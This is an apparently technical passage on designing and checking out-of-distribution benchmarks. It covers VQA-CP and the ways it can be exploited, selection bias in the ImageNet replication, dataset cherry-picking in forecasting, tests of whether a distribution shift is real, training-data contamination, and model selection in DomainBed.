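VQA-CP, short for visual question answering under changing priors, shows both what a hand-made split can reveal and how people can defeat it. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, suspected that models were answering questions about pictures without using the pictures. They built the split in four steps:

1. Pool the training and validation questions of an existing dataset.
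2. Group the questions by their opening words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", and a black dog goes in another group.
3. Give one group to the test set. Then give the training set the group that covers the most words so far found only in the test set. Repeat.
4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in training.

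No group appears in both the training and test sets, so the usual answers differ between them. In the first version of the dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The training questions still contain about 98% of the words in the test questions. Agrawal and colleagues kept the kind of picture the same because they wanted to test one weakness, not the ability to cope with unfamiliar photographs.

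The split exposed that weakness. In the second version, a model that received only the question scored 43.0% on the original split and 16.0% on VQA-CP. The scores of models that also received the picture fell sharply too, and some models changed rank. The stacked attention network, a widely used model at the time, dropped from 52.0% to 25.0%, while neural module networks dropped from 51.6% to 27.5% and overtook it.

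Problems arose when developers began designing methods for this particular test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues point out that, for questions with the same opening words, answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. A method can exploit this by favoring answers that are rare in training. They built a guesser that uses only the question's opening words and ignores the picture. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then draws an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to that count.

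Suppose that after "Is the person", the training answers are 90% "no" and 10% "yes". The weights are 1/0.9 = 1.1 for "no" and 1/0.1 = 10 for "yes", so the guesser answers "yes" 10/11.1 = 90% of the time. With two possible answers, inverting swaps the frequencies. This works only if the rare answer appears somewhere in the training data. It does, probably because the people who labelled the questions sometimes disagreed.

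This guesser scored 83.25% on yes/no questions in the OOD test, compared with 72.78% for the best published method that Teney and colleagues list. On questions that ask for a number, it scored 49.3%, compared with 31.1% for the best published method.

Teney and colleagues also built a more respectable-looking method, a regulariser, which adds a penalty during training. They show the model each question a second time with a randomly chosen picture and penalise it for giving the correct answer a high score. The idea is to stop the model from answering on the basis of the question alone. A weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns of results come from one model trained on VQA-CP, and the last from a copy retrained on VQA v2, the dataset from which the split was made:

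| Method | ID | OOD | OOD, yes/no only | ID after retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted random guesses | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 27.52 |
| Ordinary model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 59.93 |
| Ordinary model, top answer blocked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 31.84 |
| With regulariser, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 59.22 |
| With regulariser, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 57.24 |

At λ = 12, OOD accuracy rises by 16.6 points and ID accuracy falls by 10.5. Almost the whole OOD gain comes from yes/no and number questions. On all other questions, such as "What is the man holding?", accuracy rises only from 43.95% to 44.20%. The regulariser mostly makes the model avoid the usual training answer, much as blocking the top answer does.

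Most researchers would have missed the ID loss, because they measured ID accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common and the regulariser has little imbalance to invert. Retraining on VQA v2 showed a loss of 2.7 points. Teney and colleagues found the real loss by holding out 8,000 examples from the VQA-CP training data and testing the same trained model on them.

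Some of the regulariser's improvement may be genuine, because at λ = 5, OOD accuracy on the other questions rose by 2 points while ID accuracy on them fell by 2.3. The overall OOD score favours the stronger penalty, so it can't be used to find this setting. λ was also chosen using the OOD test data, which is common with this dataset because it has no official validation set.

VQA-CP is still good evidence that the older models relied on the wording of the question. However, it is poor evidence that a newer method has fixed the problem, because developers know that the shift always makes common answers rare, which they wouldn't know in practice. Teney and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include several splits, ranging from random to extreme and built on different properties, so that a single trick would help much less.

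### Matching photographs by noisy votes

A hand-set filter can also create a drop in accuracy that looks like a failure to generalise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that matched a label such as "goldfish". A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it. A low value usually means that the photograph is confusing or mislabelled.

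Recht and colleagues then drew three test sets from the same pool of photographs, with ten photographs for each label. They removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand from all three. The table compares model accuracy on each new set with accuracy on the original one, whose average selection frequency was 0.71:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
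|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any photograph with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A designer could report a severe drop, a mild one or a small gain by changing one filter. The 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that followed AlexNet.

The ranking of models hardly changed. The paper's summary of the first test set includes eight models from across the whole range of accuracy, and none moved more than three places. When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against old, the points also fell close to a straight line under all three rules. The benchmark is therefore reliable for comparing these models but not for measuring how much accuracy any of them loses on new photographs.

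*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first rule doesn't make the new photographs exactly as clear as the old ones, although that aim makes it seem the fairest. Recht and colleagues could only estimate each photograph's selection frequency, from about ten workers, and the true frequency behind a given estimate tends to differ between collections.

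Here is an invented example. Suppose every photograph is either clear, in which case 90% of workers pick it, or unclear, in which case 50% do. ImageNet has already been through one round of filtering, so 80% of its photographs are clear, but only 30% of those on Flickr are. Take the photographs that exactly eight of ten workers picked. A clear photograph gets eight votes with probability 0.194 and an unclear one with probability 0.044. The share of clear photographs among those with eight votes is therefore

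ImageNet: (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) = 95%

Flickr: (0.3 × 0.194) / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.044) = 65%

Matching on eight votes out of ten replaces clear photographs with a mixture that includes many unclear ones that got eight votes by chance. The new test set therefore looks as clear as the original when judged by votes, but it is harder.

Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a simple case. They describe the true selection frequencies s with beta distributions, a standard family of curves for proportions, with parameters (α + 1, β) for ImageNet and (α, β) for Flickr. If n workers judge each photograph, the matched set has the distribution

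p_new(s) = [n/(n + α + β)] · p_ImageNet(s) + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] · p_Flickr(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new set is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers, it is 91% like ImageNet, because more votes reduce the bias, though they never remove it.

To measure the effect on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed each original and new photograph to 40 workers. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The new ones had seemed slightly clearer in the first study because Recht and colleagues checked the match with the same votes they had used to choose the photographs, so lucky votes that got a photograph chosen also counted in the check.

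Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the drop would be if the two sets were equally clear:

| Correction | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweight the new photographs using the 40 votes | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard correction for noise in the votes (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Model the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

On the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from the way the photographs were matched, though the exact share depends on the statistical model. Engstrom and colleagues also used different workers, whom they paid more than the old ones and accepted only if they had a good record. But the effect also appears in the original votes. Repeating the matching with five of the ten workers raised the drop from 12 to 14 points, as their account predicts.

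The same error can occur wherever a designer matches two sets on a noisy measurement. Suppose a city uses one unreliable gauge to pick days from 2025 that match the rainfall of its 2024 test days. If 2025 was drier, the matched days will tend to have had less rain than the gauge recorded. A second gauge not used to pick the days would reveal the error.

### Choosing the datasets

Choosing the datasets is also a manual adjustment, and it can strongly affect the results. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) examined how far this choice can distort a comparison. They took 13 forecasting methods, from simple statistical formulas to large neural networks, and 13 common datasets, from which four can be chosen in 715 ways. They ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets that favored each method.

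| Datasets reported | Methods that can rank first | Methods that can rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | | 77% |

With four datasets, the usual number according to Roque and colleagues, six of the 13 methods can look like the best, depending on which ones are chosen. Informer, a neural network for long forecasts, can rank first on a choice of five datasets, and the temporal convolutional network TCN on a choice of six, although both rank anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. NHITS, a neural network, and ETS, a classical method that tracks level, trend and season, had the best typical rank across the collection, and ETS was the steadier of the two. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

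These figures show what a determined person could do, and Roque and colleagues do not accuse anyone of doing it. They also use "cherry-picking" for accidental choices. A researcher who picks four datasets because an earlier paper used them can end up with a flattering set by luck.

Yuan and colleagues tried to choose the datasets for their language benchmark by written rules instead of habit. Their rules against similar datasets, which include a limit of one per source of text, can be applied without scores from the task. Many earlier studies had trained on one set of film reviews and tested on a very similar one, which these rules are meant to prevent. However, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the hardest datasets, and they judged difficulty by the results of one model, T5-large for most tasks. A dataset can look hard partly because of a weakness peculiar to that model, so later comparisons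 with a different kind of model may be unfair to T5-large.

Written criteria for choosing datasets still leave researchers many decisions. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), a comparison of pretrained forecasters, lists four criteria for its 30 datasets: public availability, a spread of subjects, sufficient length and earlier use in benchmarks. When a dataset holds many series, the researchers take up to 50 of them (100 or 200 for two large collections), drop the shortest quarter, cut the rest to a common length, rescale them and average them into one. Averaging tends to smooth out irregularities in individual series, which could favour some methods over others. The paper describes these steps, so anyone who suspects such an effect can repeat the comparison without averaging.

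### Testing a hand-tuned split

The easiest safeguard is to fix the rule before running any model. Designers can study the data freely, for instance to see when traffic is lightest, as long as they don't look at model errors. If they have already seen some errors, they can tune the rule on one part of the data and apply it unchanged to another. For example, a team that chose its night hours using the Los Angeles data could apply them to the Bay Area sensors and report only that result.

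Researchers who adjust a split by hand should publish the rule and the list of examples on each side, because a description alone often isn't enough to reproduce the split. For example, Agrawal and colleagues describe the assignment of groups in VQA-CP as a greedy search, while Teney and colleagues describe it as random with a constraint on words. Researchers who rebuilt the split from these two accounts could get different test sets, but the released files show which examples belong on each side.

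Each threshold also deserves a test of its own. The designer moves it, reruns the models and checks whether they finish in the same order. Kendall's τ puts a number on this:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is fully reversed. In this invented example, a designer who trains on the other hours of the day tries four different blocks of test hours:

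| Test hours | MAE of A | MAE of B | MAE of C | τ against the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–7:00 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 1 |
| 22:00–5:00 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 9:00–16:00 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.33 |
| 12:00–19:00 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.33 |

Model A is the best choice for night hours, and moving the block by two hours doesn't change that. It is not the best at coping with unseen hours in general, though a paper that reported only the first row could easily suggest that it is. The designer should still name one rule in advance as the main result, because choosing among the four rows afterward would give four chances to find a winner.

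The last check is to try a trivial method that knows the rule behind the split. For VQA-CP this was the inverted guesser. For a traffic model trained on daytime data and tested at night, it could be a forecast that always predicts each detector's normal speed on an empty road, estimated from its fastest daytime readings. Another option is to repeat the last reading. None of the eight competitors in the ComS2T comparison is as simple as either of these. If such a method comes close to the best model, a good score on that split is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

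A benchmark that fails this test may still have a usable part. The inverted guesser scored 83.25% on yes/no questions but 0.02% on questions whose answer is something other than yes, no or a number, because these have too many possible answers to guess. Teney and colleagues therefore advise researchers still using VQA-CP to base their analysis on those questions alone.

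## Checking that the shift is real and the test comparable

A split rule states how the test data should differ from the training data, but only a measurement can show that they do. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang and colleagues criticize earlier traffic studies that tested on later weeks or hid some sensors, then claimed a shift without checking for it in the data. If the hidden sensors behave like the visible ones, a good score on them is little evidence of robustness.

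Even a real shift leaves a second question open, because the new data may simply be easier or harder to predict than the old.

### Distances between days and between sensors

Wang and colleagues use dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare two series, such as one sensor's readings on two days, and Kendall's τ to compare the order of neighbouring sensors.

DTW may match one reading with several consecutive readings in the other series, so it can stretch time to line up similar shapes. The distance is the total difference between matched readings under the cheapest matching. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of x with the first j readings of y, then

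D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

and the DTW distance is D at the end of both series. Here are three invented days, with five hourly counts each:

| Day | Counts | Hour-by-hour difference from the normal day | DTW distance from the normal day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10, 20, 60, 20, 10 | | |
| Peak one hour later | 10, 10, 20, 60, 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Twice the traffic | 20, 40, 120, 40, 20 | 120 | 120 |

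On the second day, DTW matches the first 10 with both early 10s and the peak with the peak, so the only remaining difference is at the end, where it matches 10 with 20. DTW therefore reacts strongly to a change in volume but hardly at all to a rush hour that moves by an hour. Such a shift could still hurt a model that uses the time of day, such as STID, so a designer who expects one should also report the hour-by-hour difference.

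Kendall's τ works for sensors as it did earlier for rankings of models. For n sensors with readings x in one year and y at the same hour in another, the standard formula is

τ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ sign(xᵢ − xⱼ) · sign(yᵢ − yⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose four neighbouring sensors record these flows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 2020 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 10 |

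Only B and C swap places, so five of the six pairs keep their order and τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If every sensor had lost half its traffic, τ would be 1, although DTW would show a large change.

The formula that Wang and colleagues print is different. It compares a sensor v with each of its n neighbours u:

τᵥ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σᵤ Σ sign(xᵥ⁽ⁱ⁾ − xᵤ⁽ⁱ⁾) · sign(yᵥ⁽ʲ⁾ − yᵤ⁽ʲ⁾), with i < j in the inner sum

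If i and j number the readings, the formula compares reading i in one series with a different reading j in the other. It also divides by the number of pairs of neighbours, although the sum runs over neighbours and pairs of readings. With four readings, a sensor that is always busier than its three neighbours would get a τ of 6, yet Wang and colleagues state that τ cannot exceed 1. The formula is probably a misprint, and anyone repeating the check should use the standard definition.

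Both measures need a baseline, because any two days differ. For ST-OOD, Wang and colleagues first computed both measures between days of the same year, then looked for a larger difference between years. The New York helpline and Chicago taxi data had changed mainly over time, while the other four datasets had changed mainly in the relations between places.

This diagnosis partly predicts which models lose accuracy, since node embeddings should raise error where the relations between places have changed. Removing them lowered STID's later-year error on three of the four datasets with mainly spatial change (New York speed, Zurich pedestrians and California flow). On the fourth, Chicago bicycles, the error barely changed (1.91 with the embedding and 1.92 without). On the helpline and taxi data, removing the embedding raised the error.

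### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

DTW and τ each look for one kind of change. A more general check is to train a classifier to tell training data from test data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equally many examples from the two sets and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
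3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing achieves when the sets come from the same distribution.

If there is no real difference, the accuracy on n held-out examples is roughly normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so the accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only one time in twenty.

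Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian inference with papers on deep learning. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, using 216 test examples. When both sets contained papers on Bayesian inference, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials. A benchmark designer can copy this control by using the classifier to compare odd and even weeks of the training year.

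The test becomes more sensitive with more data. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% has a 35% chance of detecting a difference with 1,000 test examples and a 99% chance with 10,000. A large benchmark will therefore almost always show a statistically significant shift. The classifier's accuracy is more informative than statistical significance, since the sets are nearly indistinguishable at 52% and barely overlap at 95%. The inputs the classifier relies on and the examples it labels most confidently also indicate where the difference comes from.

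The formula assumes independent examples, but consecutive hours of traffic data are not independent, so the designer should set aside whole days rather than individual hours. The designer also shouldn't give the classifier the date, which would reveal the answer. A classifier given only the past hour can detect a change in the inputs. If it is also given the next hour, it can detect a change in the relation between the two hours, but its accuracy won't show whether the inputs or the relation changed.

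A classifier can also tell two datasets apart by a difference that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. When Larson and Shah split film reviews by length, the two sets could be told apart almost perfectly, but the model lost no accuracy.

### When the error moves the wrong way

The change in a model's error seems a more direct test of harm, but it mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new data. These are the MAEs of five models on ST-OOD's New York speed data, trained in 2019 and tested on the same May dates in two years:

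| Model | Information about individual sensors or links | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| WaveNet | No | 5.19 | 4.47 |
| LSTM | No | 5.19 | 4.50 |
| STID | Yes | 4.65 | 6.19 |
| D²STGNN | Yes | 4.56 | 6.39 |

WaveNet, the LSTM and the MLP forecast each sensor from its own recent readings. All three improved in the later year, and the other ten models in the benchmark got worse. Wang and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy significantly, which isn't true of this dataset.

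The 2020 window fell in the first spring of the pandemic. Lighter traffic probably moved at steadier speeds, which are easier to forecast from the past hour. If so, the MLP's 15% improvement isn't evidence that it handles change, since an MLP trained on 2020 data might have done even better. STID's error rose by 1.54, but if the later data were easier to forecast, the shift itself added more than that.

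On the New York helpline data, the direction of the change depends on the measure. STID's MAE rose while its MAPE fell, and the same happened to all 13 models. The MLP's MAE, for example, rose from 2.19 to 2.69, while its MAPE fell from 63.3% to 61.9%.

Higher call volumes would produce this pattern of larger absolute error and smaller relative error even if the model fit the city's call patterns equally well. Suppose calls arrive at random at a known average rate. At four calls an hour, the best possible forecast is four, which misses by 1.6 calls on average, or 39% of the rate. At nine calls an hour, the best possible forecast is nine, which misses by 2.4 calls, or 26%.

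However, the 28% fall in requests that Wang and colleagues cite would normally move both measures in the opposite direction. Requests may have fallen earlier in the year, before the autumn test, or something else may have changed, such as how unevenly calls arrive. The average count in each test window would help show which explanation is right, and a benchmark of counts should report it beside the errors.

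### The target-trained control

A better way to separate harm from difficulty is to train a second model on data like the test data. Write E(A→B) for the error of a model trained on A and tested on B. Then

E(old→new) − E(old→old) = [E(old→new) − E(new→new)] + [E(new→new) − E(old→old)]

The first bracket is the error added by the shift, and the second is the difference in difficulty. If an MLP trained on New York's 2020 speeds had an error of 3.5, the shift would have added 0.97 to the error and the easier test would have reduced it by 1.76, which together give the drop from 5.26 to 4.47.

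*WILDS* makes the same argument with photographs of wheat. A model trained to count wheat heads in European fields is tested on photographs from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to pick out even for a model trained there. Comparing European and North American scores would then overstate how much the shift hurts the model's performance.

The full control needs as much labelled data from the new conditions as from the old, and none of the *WILDS* datasets has enough. Where possible, *WILDS* instead replaces part of the training data with examples from the new conditions, keeping the total about the same. This may understate how well a model trained only on the new conditions could do, because one model has to fit both kinds of data. For the camera traps, the designers skip the control because they randomly assigned many cameras to the training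 and test sets and expect both to be about equally hard.

Forecasters often already have the data they need. The Chicago taxi records cover all of 2014, so a designer could train a model on January to October 2014 and test it on the same dates as the model trained on 2013 data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STRAP*, a forecaster that retrieves similar past patterns, report two baselines that come close to this control. They divide each dataset into successive periods. "Pretrain" is a model trained on historical data and applied to later data unchanged, and "Retrain" is the same architecture trained from scratch whenever new data arrive. These are the average errors over the 12 forecast steps for one graph neural network:

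| Data | Pretrain, MAE | Retrain, MAE | Pretrain, MAPE | Retrain, MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality in China | 21.62 | 21.73 | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Traffic flow in California | 15.32 | 14.22 | 30.1% | 20.4% |
| Temperature inside wind turbines | 10.73 | 5.45 | 176.8% | 52.8% |

The air-quality errors are the largest by MAE, but retraining didn't reduce them. The old and retrained models differ by 0.11, far less than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 1.23 and 2.15. A reader who saw only the Pretrain column might blame the shift for an error that comes from the difficulty of forecasting air quality. For the turbines, the old model's error is about twice the retrained model's, so the shift accounts for nearly half of the old model's error. Traffic falls in between, with the old model's error 8% higher by MAE but almost 50% higher by MAPE.

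With the paper's three other architectures, Retrain was also slightly worse than Pretrain on air quality, and it always cut the MAE roughly in half on the turbines.

Retraining on newer data is still an imperfect control. Zhang and colleagues split their data 60:20:20, so if they kept each year of air-quality readings in date order, the retrained model's training data ran from January to early August and its test data came from late autumn. The seasonal shift between the two could then hide a benefit of newer data. A better control would train on days spread through the whole year and exclude the days around each test day.

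### Dividing a drop between two causes

The control shows how much accuracy new training data could recover, but not what changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) attributes part of a performance drop to changed inputs and part to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

The difficulty is that nobody can compare the relation in the two datasets for inputs that occur in only one of them. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in training and test, its shared weight is proportional to

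s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

In this invented example, a traffic model meets three kinds of hour:

| Kind of hour | Share of training data | Share of test data | Shared weight | Error in the training year | Error in the test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 20% | 3/7 | 7 | 7 |
| Busy | 40% | 40% | 4/7 | 14 | 21 |
| Jammed | 0% | 40% | 0 | | 35 |

The average error is 9.8 on the training year's held-out data and 23.8 on the test data. Under the shared weights, it is (3 × 7 + 4 × 14)/7 = 11 with the training year's errors and (3 × 7 + 4 × 21)/7 = 15 with the test year's. The rise of 14 then splits into three parts:

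- *More of the hard familiar hours:* 11 − 9.8 = 1.2
- *A changed relation in familiar hours:* 15 − 11 = 4
- *Unfamiliar hours:* 23.8 − 15 = 8.8

Real inputs have too many values for a table, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier like the one in the two-sample test:

1. Compute the model's average error on held-out training-period data and on test data.
2. Train a classifier on the inputs alone to estimate π(x), the probability that an input comes from the test set.
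3. If the two sets are the same size, weight each held-out training-period example by π(x) and each test example by 1 − π(x). For unequal sets, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the test set's share of the pooled examples.
4. Compute the weighted average error on each side.
5. Subtract neighbouring values in the order used above.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict from US census records whether someone has a job. They created each problem themselves, so they knew which part should be largest:

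| Flaw in the training data | Largest part of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy on the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia only, education left out, used in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Hard familiar inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

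The Maryland case also shows that whether a relation has changed depends on which inputs the model has. People in Maryland have more education on average, which affects employment. When education was left out of the inputs, people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Leaving out the weather could have the same effect in traffic data.

The method needs outcomes for the test data, and Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary. When training and test inputs barely overlap, the shared distribution depends on a few examples and the middle term becomes unreliable. That term can also rise because outcomes have become more random. If busy hours in the example had become more erratic, retraining wouldn't bring their error back from 21 to 14, and the target-trained control would show this.

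### Test data that a pretrained model has already met

All these checks compare the test data with a known training set. General-purpose forecasters complicate this because their developers train them on very large collections of series, and users apply them to new series without further training. A dataset in a results table can be new to a small model trained from scratch but familiar to a pretrained one.

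Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The Australian Electricity Demand dataset, for instance, was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer but served as an unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM.

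Dataset names are a poor guide to such overlaps, so a designer has to compare the values themselves. One electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in another, and some collections contain rescaled or averaged copies. Meyer and colleagues advise treating hourly and weekly versions of one series as dependent.

Information can also leak about a series that the model never saw. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model trained on bus, road and train data forecast Madrid's metro ridership. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, and 248 when it also covered the test period, because the same events affect all forms of transport.

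Madrid is a favourable case for leakage because nearly all the training series were related to the target. Meyer and colleagues therefore also trained a small model on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and used it to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, in 2020. When the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, the MAE up to 1 May was about 217. When the data ran through 2020, the MAE was about 190, and it was lower in eight of ten runs. After May the two versions did equally well, so the advantage was confined to the crash.

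This is a problem for ST-OOD, because the shift in most of its datasets is largely the pandemic. A forecaster pretrained on any city's 2020 traffic has already been trained on that shift, even if its data included nothing from New York or Zurich. Its score would reflect how well it learned the pandemic's effects and would be weak evidence of how it might handle the next disruption.

Meyer and colleagues set two requirements for a clean test. Developers may pretrain on whatever they like, so the designer must supply data that could not have been in any training collection. The test must also begin after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Old public datasets fail these requirements for most new models, but they are still usable for models trained from scratch on data the designer controls.

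### Scores before and after a training cutoff

Language models have the same problem. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its cutoff, the date at which its training data end. If the model does worse on the later questions, they infer that it had memorised some of the earlier ones.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that this sign depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model turn theorems from 26 months of mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems. Eight models with different cutoffs scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from later papers, possibly because those papers contained easier results.

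The pattern changed when the models had to fill in gaps in the papers' abstracts. On one set of mathematics papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. On 400 of the team's own papers, the fall was only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Rewriting had the opposite effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. Scores had clearly fallen after the cutoff, but the fall was no longer clear once a language model had reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

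Flat scores therefore don't prove that a test is clean. The team checked this with OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the gap-filling questions and 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

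Rewording these questions may stop a model from recalling their source, in which case the contamination no longer raises its score. A flat curve alone can't establish this, because the curve would also be flat if easier questions after the cutoff offset the benefit of memorised ones before it.

A fall in performance at the cutoff can still be informative if the design rules out other causes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies a date-based test to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in their original wording. The test flags GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.017, and finds nothing at the mismatched dates. If the problems had become harder on some date, both models should have done worse from that date on.

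The lack of a sudden fall is weaker evidence. *InteractBench* (2026), another programming benchmark, plots each model's average score on problems released from a given year onward, for successively later starting years. The six curves change gradually, which counts against one sharp boundary between memorised and new problems but doesn't rule out contamination spread over many years. A designer who has the original problems could also reword them and compare each model's scores on the two versions, separately for problems from before and after that model's cutoff.

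## Selecting models and baselines without the shifted test data

A model can benefit from test data it was never trained on if its developers choose between versions using test scores instead of validation scores.

Suppose a team trains a forecaster on 2019 traffic and keeps the version that does best on 2020 traffic. That choice relies on information about the pandemic's effect on traffic that nobody had in December 2019. The resulting score therefore doesn't measure performance under an unforeseen change, which is what the benchmark is for.

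Part of the gain from choosing a model by its score on the shifted test data is luck. If 20 versions all have a true MAE of 20, and their test scores vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest score will average about 19.1. A larger test set shrinks this effect, but it doesn't remove the rest of the gain, which comes from knowledge of the shift. For example, the researchers who tuned penalties on VQA-CP's test data picked the strength that best suited a test in which the usual answers were rare.

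### What each selection rule assumes

| Selection rule | Data used to choose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Held-out examples from the training sources | The best model on familiar data is also the best after the shift |
| Leave-one-source-out | Each training source in turn | The new source differs from the training sources about as much as they differ from each other |
| Separate OOD validation | A source or period used in neither training nor testing | The validation shift favours the same models as the test shift |
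| Test-set selection ("oracle") | Data from the test distribution | The developer knows the change in advance |

The rules can disagree. In this invented example, a team trains a traffic model on three cities for use in a fourth, and compares the MAE of two settings:

| Validation data | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen days in the same three cities | 15 | 17 |
| City 1, after training on 2 and 3 | 22 | 19 |
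| City 2, after training on 1 and 3 | 25 | 20 |
| City 3, after training on 1 and 2 | 28 | 21 |

ID validation picks A. Leave-one-source-out picks B, whose average over the held-out cities is 20, compared with 25 for A, and the team then retrains B on all three cities. B is more likely to do better in a fourth city, but A is probably better for next month's traffic in the original three. With 20 settings to compare, leave-one-source-out takes 60 training runs plus the final one, while ID validation takes 20.

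A separate OOD validation set needs only one run per setting, but it takes up a source that could have been used for training. It can also mislead if its shift differs in kind from the test shift. For example, validating on a holiday period gives little evidence about which model will perform best with new sensors.

### How DomainBed erased the gains

Domain generalisation studies how to train on several sources, or domains, and predict well on a new one. Researchers had long compared algorithms under different networks, datasets and model-selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting models, and built a common testbed called DomainBed.

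Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran 14 algorithms on seven image datasets. They drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain, and used the same searches to compare ID validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and oracle selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, training 58,000 models in total.

Their baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled sources. No algorithm beat it by more than one point under any of the three rules, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. ERM, tuned with ID validation, also matched the best published results, which came from a different algorithm on each dataset:

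| Dataset | Best published accuracy | Tuned ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 65.5% | 66.5% |

Careful selection was only one reason ERM compared well with the other algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used ResNet-50, while some of the earlier papers used the smaller ResNet-18. In addition, many of the algorithms become ERM at certain settings, such as when a penalty's weight is zero, so they will rarely do much worse than ERM in a fair search.

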